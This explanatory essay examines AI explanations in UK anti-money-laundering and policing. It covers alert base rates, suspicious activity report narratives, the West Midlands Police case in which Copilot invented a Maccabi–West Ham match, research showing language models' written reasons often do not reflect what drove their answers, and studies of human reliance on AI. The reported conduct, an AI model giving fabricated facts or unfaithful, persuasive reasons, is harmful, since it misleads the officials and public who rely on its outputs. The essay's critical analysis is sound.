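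To suspect something, a person must think there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful, that the relevant facts exist". According to the case summary *Da Silva, Regina v*, the judges held that a vague feeling of unease is not enough, but that the suspicion need not be clear, aimed at specific facts or based on reasonable grounds.

A nominated officer therefore faces two tests. The first depends on what the officer actually thinks and has a low threshold. The second depends on what a reasonable person would have thought with the same information, so the officer can't avoid it by refusing to think about an alert.

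### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank has a million customers and 0.1% of them are laundering money. Its model flags 90% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else.

| | Launderers | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,880 alerts, 900 are correct, or about 4%. The model is still useful, because a flagged customer is about 43 times as likely to be a launderer as a customer picked at random. But the bank has 999 honest customers for every launderer, so even a small error rate produces many false alerts. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the bank spends 10,440 hours on reviews, 9,990 of them on innocent customers.

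Catching more launderers hardly changes the proportion of correct alerts. If the model caught every launderer, the proportion would be 4.8%. Halving the false alerts, from 2% of honest customers to 1%, would increase it to 8.3%. A bank can usually do this by raising the score that triggers an alert, but it will then miss more than 100 launderers.

Real banks don't know these figures for their own customers, because the National Crime Agency does not routinely tell them what became of their reports. A bank can count how many alerts its staff passed on, but not how many of those customers were criminals. A model trained on past reports learns what investigators found suspicious. If they missed a certain kind of laundering for ten years, the model will probably miss it too, and its test results won't reveal the problem.

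### "The model scored it highly"

A lawyer could argue that a 4% chance is more than fanciful, and the definition in Da Silva contains no percentage. But if an alert alone were enough, the bank would have to report all 20,880 customers. A bank with ten million customers and the same model would send 208,800 reports a year, nearly a quarter of the current national total.

The better reply is that an officer has to think something about "the relevant facts", and a score doesn't contain any. An officer who knows only that a customer scored 0.91 can't say which payments might be criminal or what the crime might be. The 4% is also an average over all the alerts, including those that an investigator could clear in five minutes by looking at the payment references, so it no longer describes a particular customer once she has looked at theirs.

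This reply is weaker when the score is unusually reliable. Suppose the bank investigated its 200 highest-scoring alerts in depth and found good evidence of laundering in 120 of them. An officer who closed the next alert with a similar score without any inquiry would struggle to argue that he had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. A very high score can oblige a bank to investigate quickly, but it doesn't give the officer anything to tell the police.

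He needs facts for the report's *narrative*, the part that sets out in words why the bank is suspicious. A poor one might read, "Our monitoring system gave this customer a risk score of 0.91." That number means nothing to the NCA, since another bank's 0.91 comes from another model. A more useful narrative about an invented student might run:

"On 3 March the account received 12 payments of between £150 and £400 from people with no earlier link to the customer. Within an hour of the last payment, he sent £3,100 to a crypto exchange abroad. He told us he was a student with an income of £600 a month. Two of the payers have complained that they paid for concert tickets that never arrived."

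A detective can check each of these sentences by ringing the payers, writing to the exchange and finding out whether the student has a job. She can also disagree with the bank's conclusion, which she couldn't do with a score.

Evidence from outside the UK suggests that businesses find it hard to explain why activity is suspicious. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus receives more than 24,000 suspicious financial activity reports in one year* (2026) describes an assessment by that country's financial intelligence unit, which found weak explanations among the faults in the reports it received. The unit also rejected 185 reports at submission for technical faults, such as narratives that broke the rules on length. Length rules won't fix weak explanations, because a narrative can meet them without giving a reason for suspicion. The article doesn't give the number of weak explanations or mention whether AI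 systems had raised the alerts, so it is not evidence that AI causes them.

### How an explanation helps, and how it misleads

Suppose the treasurer and the student get the same score. The screen shows the same three feature contributions for both: many new payers, money leaving quickly and a payment abroad. The investigator then looks into both accounts.

| | Treasurer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | Players and parents who live near the club | Strangers in eight towns |
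| Payment references | "Tour", "Jack tour money" | "Tickets", "2 x Saturday" |
| Recipient | A youth hostel in the Netherlands | A crypto exchange |
| Same month last year | Much the same pattern | Nothing like it |

The explanation is identical for both men, so the investigator can't use it to tell them apart, but it does show her where to look. She can go straight to the payers and the recipient and clear the treasurer in minutes, when she might otherwise have started by reading a year of statements.

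It can also lead her to count the same facts twice, as the burglary analyst might, because the student's score already includes his many new payers and rapid payment abroad. The ticket complaints are separate evidence because they were not among the model's inputs. Given the alert alone, the odds of laundering are about 1 to 22. If such complaints are 20 times as common among flagged launderers as among other flagged customers, they raise the odds to about 20 to 22, or just under an even chance.

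The opposite mistake is to close an alert once the investigator has found an innocent reason for the bars. Suppose the treasurer did collect £3,100 for the tour, but also paid £9,000 of a friend's cash into the account that month. The model gave little weight to cash, so an explanation faithful to the model directs the investigator to the transfers. She finds the hostel and closes the alert without investigating the cash, so she misses the crime.

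A bar for the destination country needs particular care. It may be long because past investigators often reported customers who sent money there, many of whom may have been supporting their parents. An investigator who treats the bar as evidence against the next customer unknowingly repeats her colleagues' suspicion. Across thousands of alerts, though, the same bars could help the bank find the problem. If investigators keep closing the alerts in which that country contributed most, the bank has good reason to change the model.

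### How well firms understand their models

The Bank of England's 2024 survey had 118 respondents. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The main reason for partial understanding was that firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own. This matters for financial crime because suppliers provided 64% of the AI uses in risk and compliance, which usually includes anti-money-laundering work. A third of respondents already used AI to detect fraud.

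Of firms using AI, 81% had at least one method of explaining it, most often feature importance (72%) or Shapley values (64%). Feature importance ranks the inputs across the whole model, which helps the people who maintain it but doesn't show an investigator why a particular customer was flagged. Shapley values can show how each input contributed to that customer's result. The firms were answering about all their AI, from chatbots to insurance pricing, so a bank could be among the 81% without showing its investigators any explanations.

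The Bank of England and the FCA published a new edition of their AI survey on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI. This edition asked about understanding differently. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems from suppliers. For the most important supplier systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

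Legal 500 also cautions that the respondents and questions changed between editions, and that the detailed findings rest on 105 firms. The two surveys can't show whether firms now understand their models better, but both show the same gap between systems that firms build and systems that they buy. Even if a supplier assures a bank that its model passed every test, the investigator will still not know why it flagged the student. The bank would do better to have the contract require reasons with each alert and notice of any change to the model.

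Some firms doubt that they can maintain this sort of understanding. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at meetings in late 2025 said it was no longer tenable to trace how inputs lead to outputs in the most complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. That would suit card fraud, where the victim notices the missing money and tells the bank, but it suits money laundering much less well, because nobody complains and the bank rarely learns whether the model was right.

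### What the regulators expect

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice. It covers AI in general and creates no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists what the regulator wants to see, including controls that ensure firms can explain decisions and human oversight that is more than box-ticking. The FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving AI, which left gaps in their records.

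Much of the FCA's advice on explanation is about customers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, but wants customers to know when a firm is using AI, what the AI does and what they can do if it goes wrong. A bank can't follow that advice with a customer it has just reported. The advice on records and oversight still applies to suspicious activity reports. The bank should be able to show, perhaps years later, what the model flagged, what the investigator checked and why the officer did or didn't report it.

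A bank with poor records risks enforcement action as well as criticism. On 31 March 2026 the FCA had 127 open enforcement operations, and 18 of them concerned firms' systems and controls against financial crime, according to Mondaq's *FCA*. Those 18 operations cover every kind of weakness in the controls, and the figure doesn't show how many involved AI.

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards on money laundering, also asks countries to require banks to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime. This applies whether a cashier noticed the payment or a model flagged it, so a bank can't defend a missed report by pointing to a model's low score if its staff had facts that gave reasonable grounds for suspicion.

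### What the agency does with the reports

More than 2,300 reports reach the NCA on an average day. The agency analyses them for leads and for wider patterns, and sends the most sensitive to the organisations that should investigate. It makes most of the others available to UK law enforcement through a secure channel. AMLP Forum's *NCA's 2024-25 SARs Annual Report shows record high reporting, unprecedented asset denial* says that a new digital service should improve the data and the analysis, and notes progress in data partnerships. (The number of reports was not in fact a record.)

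The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that the reports assisted in denying suspects £230.4m in the year ending 2023, or 36% of all the assets denied that year. "Assisted" is a loose term, and some of the money might have been recovered anyway. The same document gives a larger figure, £272.6m, for requests for a defence alone, although these are only one kind of report. The two figures evidently count different things and cannot be added together. Neither shows how many reports were about innocent people.

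Combining data from several banks can reveal links that no single bank could see. Suppose four banks each report a student who received a dozen payments and sent the money to a crypto exchange. Each student might just have been selling his own tickets. If an analyst at the agency finds that all four paid into the same crypto wallet, she has strong evidence of organised fraud and can explain the link in one sentence.

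But four reports may have a single origin. The banks that sent and received a payment may both report it, or several banks may have bought the same faulty model. The analyst can spot this if the narratives give dates, amounts and names, but not if they give only high scores.

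## Reasons written by language models

A bank investigator could ask a large language model to write the narrative for a suspicious activity report, and it would produce tidy reasons in seconds. Police officers already use Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on such models, to draft reports and summarise information. A reader who can see that a score or a coloured bar needs interpreting may still accept a paragraph of reasons in good English as the explanation.

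### How a model writes a reason

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, based on all the text so far, including the user's question. The software picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Suppose an analyst pastes in the records of two burglaries and asks whether the same person committed both, and why. The model might give "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. If the software picks "yes", the model continues from that word and will probably write that the houses are close together and the burglar got in the same way. If the software picks "no", the model will probably mention the eight months between the crimes. Both reasons would read well, but the analyst couldn't see from either one that the model could easily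 have given the opposite answer.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can improve the answer, because the model then builds on what it has written. But the reasoning is also generated text, and it may leave out things that affected the answer.

A feature contribution, such as the 0.325 for geography in the invented burglary tool, measures how the tool behaves, though with some limits. A language model's statement that it relied mainly on distance involves no such measurement.

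The analyst could take a rough measurement herself by deleting the addresses from the records and asking the same question twenty times, since the answer can vary between runs. If "yes" comes up as often as before, distance probably mattered little, whatever the model wrote. This works best for questions with short answers, because a four-page summary has no single score to compare.

### Tests of written reasons

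Researchers can test written reasons in a similar way, by adding a remark that shouldn't affect the answer to a question. For example, a detective might ask whether two witness statements conflict, and mention that her inspector thinks they do. If the model usually answers "no" without that remark and "yes" with it, the remark changed the answer. A faithful reason would then mention the inspector's opinion, rather than just list small differences between the statements.

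*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a University of Leeds preprint that uses policing as its main case, summarises research on the reasons language models give for their answers. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' step-by-step reasons often don't reflect what determined the answer. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found that models already on the market also gave such reasons under realistic conditions. Barez and colleagues concluded the same year that nobody should treat a model's written reasoning as evidence that its workings can be understood.

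Relins and Birks report that this happens at "measurable rates" but give no figure, and one answer in three would matter far more than one in a thousand. The rate may also differ between models and between questions, so a force would need to measure it on its own kind of work. The research shows that a reader can't reliably tell from the text alone which reasons are faithful, but it doesn't show that most are false.

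Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy. The inspector may have been right about the two statements, in which case the model gave a correct answer and a misleading reason for it.

### The match that never took place

In 2025 West Midlands Police relied on false information from Copilot, and two official inquiries later partly traced how it spread. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had to consider whether away fans should attend. The force at first planned for them to come. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the "tipping point" was the force's view of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

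Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which he then led. He judged the force's first spoken briefing to the group, on 7 October, largely accurate. Two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The force replied on 10 October with a letter that contained inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee established that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. On 16 October the group decided that no away fans should attend.

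After public criticism, the group arranged to consider the matter again on 24 October, and its chair asked the force for a written report. The report said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the statement came from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact.

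The invented match reached the group after it had decided on the ban, so it can't explain the original decision. The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam reached it before. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, including these:

| The force's report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers were deployed | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
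| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Senior officers then repeated some of the false information to MPs. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He wrote to correct this six days later.

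The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. But others in the force knew by then, and he had already faced a direct question about AI in December. The MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in his leadership, and he announced his retirement (The Jewish Chronicle, *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*).

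Judging by the IOPC's update of 26 August 2026, no one has yet faced a disciplinary hearing. By then, the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. It saw an indication that a serving senior officer, a staff member and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct, and it was investigating two other senior officers for potential misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. When the investigation ends, the IOPC will decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

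### Which check failed

The check on sources failed first. Looking up Maccabi's fixtures for November 2023 would have taken a minute and required no knowledge of how Copilot works. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the report, but Cooke found that some of the material never passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

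Supervision also failed. The most senior level of the force approved the report, although several of its claims contradicted official Dutch documents that the force had already assessed. Cooke concluded that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing view, had influenced what the force told the advisory group and how strongly. The advisory group didn't correct this, and when its chair asked for a clearer rationale, the force supplied more claims, which the group didn't test.

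A better explanation from Copilot would probably not have prevented the error. Neither inquiry found that an officer had believed the match was real because the model gave a convincing reason for it. If someone had asked Copilot why it included the match, it could easily have written a plausible answer. A note saying "from an AI search, not yet checked" would have been much more useful, because every later reader would have known what to verify. Without such a note, the claim looked like police information by the time it reached the advisory group.

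Banning Copilot would not have prevented every error. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, they were talking about a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Nobody can establish exactly what the commanders said, because the officer who took handwritten notes of the meeting disposed of them after writing them up in an email.

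### The illusion of explainability

Relins and Birks think the problem is more fundamental than careless checking. They distinguish *narrow AI*, which developers build for one task, from *general-purpose AI*, which will attempt any task a user can describe. Developers of a narrow system such as a face matcher decide what counts as a correct answer before they start. They can then count errors, compare error rates between ethnic groups, and vary the inputs to see what affected a score.

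A general-purpose model can take in and return almost any text. There is often no agreed standard for a correct summary, and no fixed list of input features to vary. Research into the internal workings of language models is still experimental, and a force that uses a commercial model through the supplier's service also can't see those workings.

A language model will write reasons for any output, which Relins and Birks call a "compelling illusion of explainability". If a rule requires an explanation, the tool supplies a paragraph that looks like one, so the force believes it has complied. The failure would be obvious if the model gave no reasons. The police chiefs' AI covenant, for example, lists "explainable" among its six principles, according to the National Policing Institute's *American Policing Is Adopting AI Faster Than It Can Govern It* (2026). A force could appear to meet that principle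 with reasons that have little to do with how the model reached its output.

Most frameworks also rely on a person to review the output. Relins and Birks argue that this makes sense for a face match, where the officer adds information that the software lacks, but not for a written analysis. To find a mistake in a written analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself. A reviewer who can do that didn't need the model, they say, and approval from one who can't means little.

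They add that fluent writing is persuasive whether or not it is correct. They cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study is a good reason to distrust a model tuned to persuade, but it doesn't show that a well-written summary of a case file is less accurate than a badly written one.

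### What a link to the source can do

Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it, although the argument about human review assumes otherwise. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a kidnapping case in which an AI tool reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. If such a tool gives an officer a clip and a time code, she can watch the clip and decide what it shows. She can check a written summary in a similar way if each sentence links to a page of the case file.

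A link to a source lets a reader check a claim, though it is not strictly an explanation, since the model may have written the claim for some other reason and added the link afterwards. A detective who reads that a witness saw a blue van mostly wants to know whether the witness said so. She can check the witness's statement and cite it in her own justification, so she does not need a faithful account of the model's reasoning for claims of this kind.

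The links still have to be opened. Suppose a summary has 50 sentences, two of them are false, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, which may be much less than reading the whole file. If the detective is busy and checks ten at random, she will miss both false sentences about 64% of the time:

(40 × 39) ÷ (50 × 49) ≈ 0.64

She would do better to start with the sentences that would change her decision if they were wrong.

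Like other explanations, links can't show what the system left out. If a suspect's phone contains 40,000 messages and the model's summary omits the one that supports his alibi, every link in the summary may still be correct.

Wording is even harder to check. Relins and Birks warn that a model may call one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Either word could link to an accurate description of a man shouting, so a reader who opened one link would find nothing wrong and would have to compare many summaries to notice the pattern.

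The source may be wrong too. Linking to a website that repeats a false claim makes the claim look credible, and if the website copied it from another AI system, the reader may never be able to trace its origin. West Midlands Police had reliable Dutch documents and still misreported them, so good sources are not enough unless someone checks the draft against them.

Relins and Birks are therefore most convincing about outputs such as "this man poses a high risk to his partner", which no single page can confirm, and less convincing about facts that a reader can look up. They would reply that forces can't easily separate risky uses from routine ones. For example, a supervisor may use a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether to escalate a safety concern. The Birmingham case supports this view, since looking up a club's previous matches must have seemed routine.

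They want forces to prefer narrow tools where these would work, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can test it on specific police tasks. The government plans to move faster. Besides the pilots of tools that summarise digital evidence, the NPCC describes a tool that prepares and quality-checks case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national roll-out in 2027. The pilots of the summarising tools could answer part of the objection if they measured how often a linked page supports the sentence beside it and how many important facts the summaries omit.

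### Police rules on generative tools

The College of Policing's national guidance, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), should be read with guidance on data ethics, a checklist for responsible AI, and the police chiefs' AI playbook, covenant and strategy. An officer who only wants to know whether she can paste a statement into Copilot needs shorter guidance.

The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* announces an online course on Copilot, which forces can get through a national agreement with Microsoft. The course came out in August 2026, the day before the IOPC's update on the Maccabi case. Its principle is "Use. Check. Own", and it tells staff to recognise the tool's limits and apply professional judgement. This advice is sound but incomplete. "Check" has to mean opening an independent source, because asking Copilot whether its answer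 is correct only produces more generated text.

Forces also set their own conditions. According to the IOPC (2026), Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, but told staff not to enter operational, sensitive or personal data. This rule protects confidentiality, but it excludes most case papers, so an officer who follows it can't give the model the witness statement that a summary should link to. The rule still allows factual questions, such as when a football club last played in Britain. A force with this rule therefore needs a second one requiring staff to confirm such answers elsewhere before using them.

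The IOPC told police chiefs in October 2026 that AI policies should fit officers' daily work, and that it would be concerned if some forces still had none. It knows of AI misconduct cases that forces have handled without referring them, so its caseload understates the problem. Luck reports in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* that the IOPC's director general also warned that misuse of AI could cause trials to collapse.

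One of the IOPC's investigations concerns a Derbyshire detective who allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and who allegedly entered sensitive case data. The force referred the matter on 23 June 2026, and the IOPC began investigating in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). The detective has received notice of an investigation for alleged gross misconduct. The IOPC announced no finding in its October statement, and the allegations remain unproven.

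Whatever the result of that case, any force that lets officers draft with Copilot has to decide whether Copilot may write the reasons in a decision log. A log exists so that someone can later find out why an officer acted. If a model writes the reasons, they may be good reasons that the officer never considered. An officer can avoid this by writing her own reasons first, using the model only to tidy the wording, and checking that the meaning hasn't changed.

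## Whether explanations improve judgement and whether testing can replace them

The usual argument for giving analysts explanations is that people follow AI outputs even when the outputs are wrong, and that they notice more of the errors when they can see the reasons for an output. If both are true, explanations should reduce mistakes.

Researchers have tested the premises and the conclusion in controlled experiments, though often on students and members of the public rather than people who make these decisions for a living.

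### Whether people follow wrong outputs

In *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, Morar and Baber (2017) had undergraduates control traffic lights on roads joining a highway. Each participant saw a map, a graph of the traffic and an action suggested by a computer. The computer was reliable 25% of the time in some trials and 81% in others. Participants mostly ignored the less reliable computer, but they tended to accept the more reliable one's suggestions even when these were wrong.

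Baber and colleagues add that participants often tried to confirm the computer's answer instead of using it to support a decision of their own. They think reliability a little above 80% is especially awkward, because users have to check every answer in detail even though most checks will find no errors. Users can ignore a computer that is usually wrong, and could safely trust a perfect one.

Even so, the participants did better than the computer would have alone. With the 81% version, they were right about 94% of the time. The system failed in about 19% of those trials, so even if the participants made all their mistakes when it failed, they still caught roughly two-thirds of its failures.

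Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people's judgements depend on when they see the AI's answer. They recruited 150 members of the public in Spain online. Each participant read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half gave their own rating before they saw the AI's and half gave it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The table shows the share of participants who gave the correct rating.

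| | Rated the case before seeing the AI's answer | Rated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI right (correct in both cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Wrong advice made people's judgements much worse, but few people simply accepted it. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong answer when they could confirm or change it. Of the 76 who saw that answer first, 15 accepted it, 26 corrected it and the other 35 chose "medium". The AI's answer had made those 35 unsure of a case that most people could judge correctly on their own. A police force that counted only how often its officers overruled a tool would miss this effect, because it would record all 35 as having overruled the AI.

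Judging first gave people limited protection against the wrong answer. Among those who judged first, the share who were correct fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the wrong answer and could revise their own.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 260 people judged nine clearer cases, rating guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's answer and 28 among those who had. Both groups still leaned towards innocence, as the witness evidence suggested they should. The benefit of correct advice was no longer statistically significant, so the first experiment may have overstated how much a correct output helps.

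This evidence doesn't establish how professionals behave. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which laypeople and professionals acted alike. They also report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. The low rate is consistent with automation bias but doesn't establish it, because agreement is a mistake only when the tool is wrong. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found that such tools had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges ignore a tool, they won't follow its errors, but explanations won't improve their use of it either.

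### Whether reasons help people notice errors

Agudo and colleagues showed their participants no explanations. In half of Morar and Baber's trials, the computer gave a reason for its suggestion and the participant also had to select a reason. Decisions in those trials took about 9.5 seconds instead of six, and with the reliable computer they were slightly less accurate. This is a weak test of explanations, because some participants regarded the form for selecting a reason as a separate task and it may have distracted them.

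*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. Participants answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was correct, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The estimate is imprecise, so explanations may still help a little more with wrong predictions than with correct ones, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

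The wording of an explanation may also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI, which means they overruled it correctly more often than wrongly. The share was about the same with neutrally worded explanations and lower with explanations written to be persuasive. The analysis was exploratory and another team should repeat it, but it is another reason to be cautious about fluent explanations from language models.

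The best evidence for the argument comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalysed two earlier studies. In one, people had to spot deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. Explanations were more useful in the first study because they gave people information they didn't already have. Few people know which words are typical of a fake review, but most can see that a review is hostile without having the word "awful" highlighted.

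By that reasoning, a bar labelled "distance" would be little help to a burglary analyst who can already see both addresses. She would learn more from a note that the tool had treated a blank "method of entry" box as a match.

However, a gain in overall accuracy does not show that people noticed more errors. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and an analyst 60%. Anything that makes her follow the tool more often, even a meaningless chart, will raise her accuracy, but she will also accept more of the tool's mistakes. Researchers therefore have to report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong, as in the calibrated-reliance study.

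Explanations could also affect judgement more gradually. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that they may teach people which features matter. An analyst who sees for a year that time of day barely affects the tool's rankings might search differently when the tool is unavailable. A short experiment would miss that benefit, as well as the harm if the tool had learned a false pattern and the analyst adopted it.

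### What the combined studies found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

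People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant. What mattered was who was better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

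| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, training officers to do the task without the tool might help them catch its errors more than improving the explanations would.

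Vaccaro and colleagues compared results with and without explanations across experiments that also differed widely in their tasks, tools and participants, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from explanations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at the question more directly, using 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. People did better with explained AI than with no AI, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better with explained AI than with AI that gave no explanation, in comparisons covering 7,706. Studies at higher risk of bias from weak design or reporting tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature contributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

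The clearest evidence from professionals concerns dermatologists. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers 16 sets of results in which people received explained advice, with 1,423 participants in total. One dataset came from expert dermatologists, who were no more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Keeping the human and AI judgements independent and then combining them raised accuracy by three percentage points. This approach beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so their independent judgement could add almost nothing.

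Dermatologists' work is closer to a face examiner's than to that of an analyst weighing a hundred documents. The six analysts who used LATIS were professionals doing their own work, but nobody measured whether its coloured cells made them more accurate. A force therefore has good evidence that people can follow wrong outputs, but little evidence that an explanation will stop them. There is a stronger case for asking analysts to record their own view before they see the tool's output, provided that somebody else then examines any disagreement. Agudo and colleagues recommend a human auditor or committee for this, because their participants gave up correct judgements when they had to resolve the conflict alone.

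### Whether a well-tested tool needs an explanation

If explanations improve judgement so little, a police force could drop them and rely on tests instead. Officers already rely on tests when they use breathalysers. Few could explain the chemistry, but that is acceptable because the device measures one known substance, it is checked against samples of known strength, and a driver who fails at the roadside takes a second test at the station.

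This argument holds for an AI system only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, the error rates stay stable, and good average performance is enough for a decision about one person. Facial recognition is a reasonable case for examining these conditions because independent testers can count its errors.

The *threshold* is the lowest similarity score that the software reports as a match. The *false positive rate* is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. As with a bank's alerts, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed people.

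These rates can differ between groups. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 searches for people who are not in a database, 90,000 for people in group A and 10,000 for people in group B. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, group A | 90 (0.1%) | 18 (0.02%) |
| False matches, group B | 400 (4%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| False matches overall | 490 (0.49%) | 48 (0.05%) |
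| People in the database whom the software misses | 5% | 20% |

At the low threshold, a supplier could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 0.5 per cent, even though group B's rate is eight times the advertised rate and 40 times group A's. The high threshold removes about nine in ten of the false matches, but group B's rate is still 15 times group A's, and the software misses four times as many of the people police are looking for as it does at the low threshold.

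A test also needs enough people from each group. If a laboratory ran only 100 searches for members of group B and saw no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that police outsourced the accuracy and bias tests for the roll-out of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company. Outside testing is better than relying on the supplier's own figures. But police cannot apply a result for live cameras to retrospective searches, even if the software is the same, because the databases differ so much in size.

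Suppose a stranger's photograph has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold. A live camera that compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 will raise a false alert for about one person in 1,000. A search of the 19 million photographs on the police national database will produce 1.9 false matches on average and has about an 85% chance of producing at least one.

Error rates can change after testing because suppliers update their software, police change thresholds, and cameras and databases change. The New Statesman reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition after it found problems with the algorithm. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, rightly called this good practice. Essex had to keep checking the system after it went into use, which shows that a force can't treat approval as permanent.

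The bias in the national retrospective search, which became public in December 2025, shows that an average can hide higher error rates for some groups. Wilding found that forces already knew about the extra false matches for women and people of colour when they lobbied for a lower threshold. Testing had measured the problem, but the forces still had to decide how many false matches to accept and who would bear them, and they could not get that answer from any accuracy figure.

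An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, but can also confuse this with how often the system wrongly flags a passer-by. In the early Metropolitan Police trials that Daragh Murray studied, only eight of 42 matches were correct. If 100,000 people had walked past the cameras, which is an invented number, the 34 other alerts would give a false positive rate of 0.034%. The force could then correctly say that the system almost never made a mistake about a passer-by, even though four in five of its alerts were wrong.

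Even a correct figure for a type of alert is only a starting point for a decision about one person. In Alvi Choudhury's case, the officers could not have learned from any test result how old his photograph was or how far he lived from the burglary.

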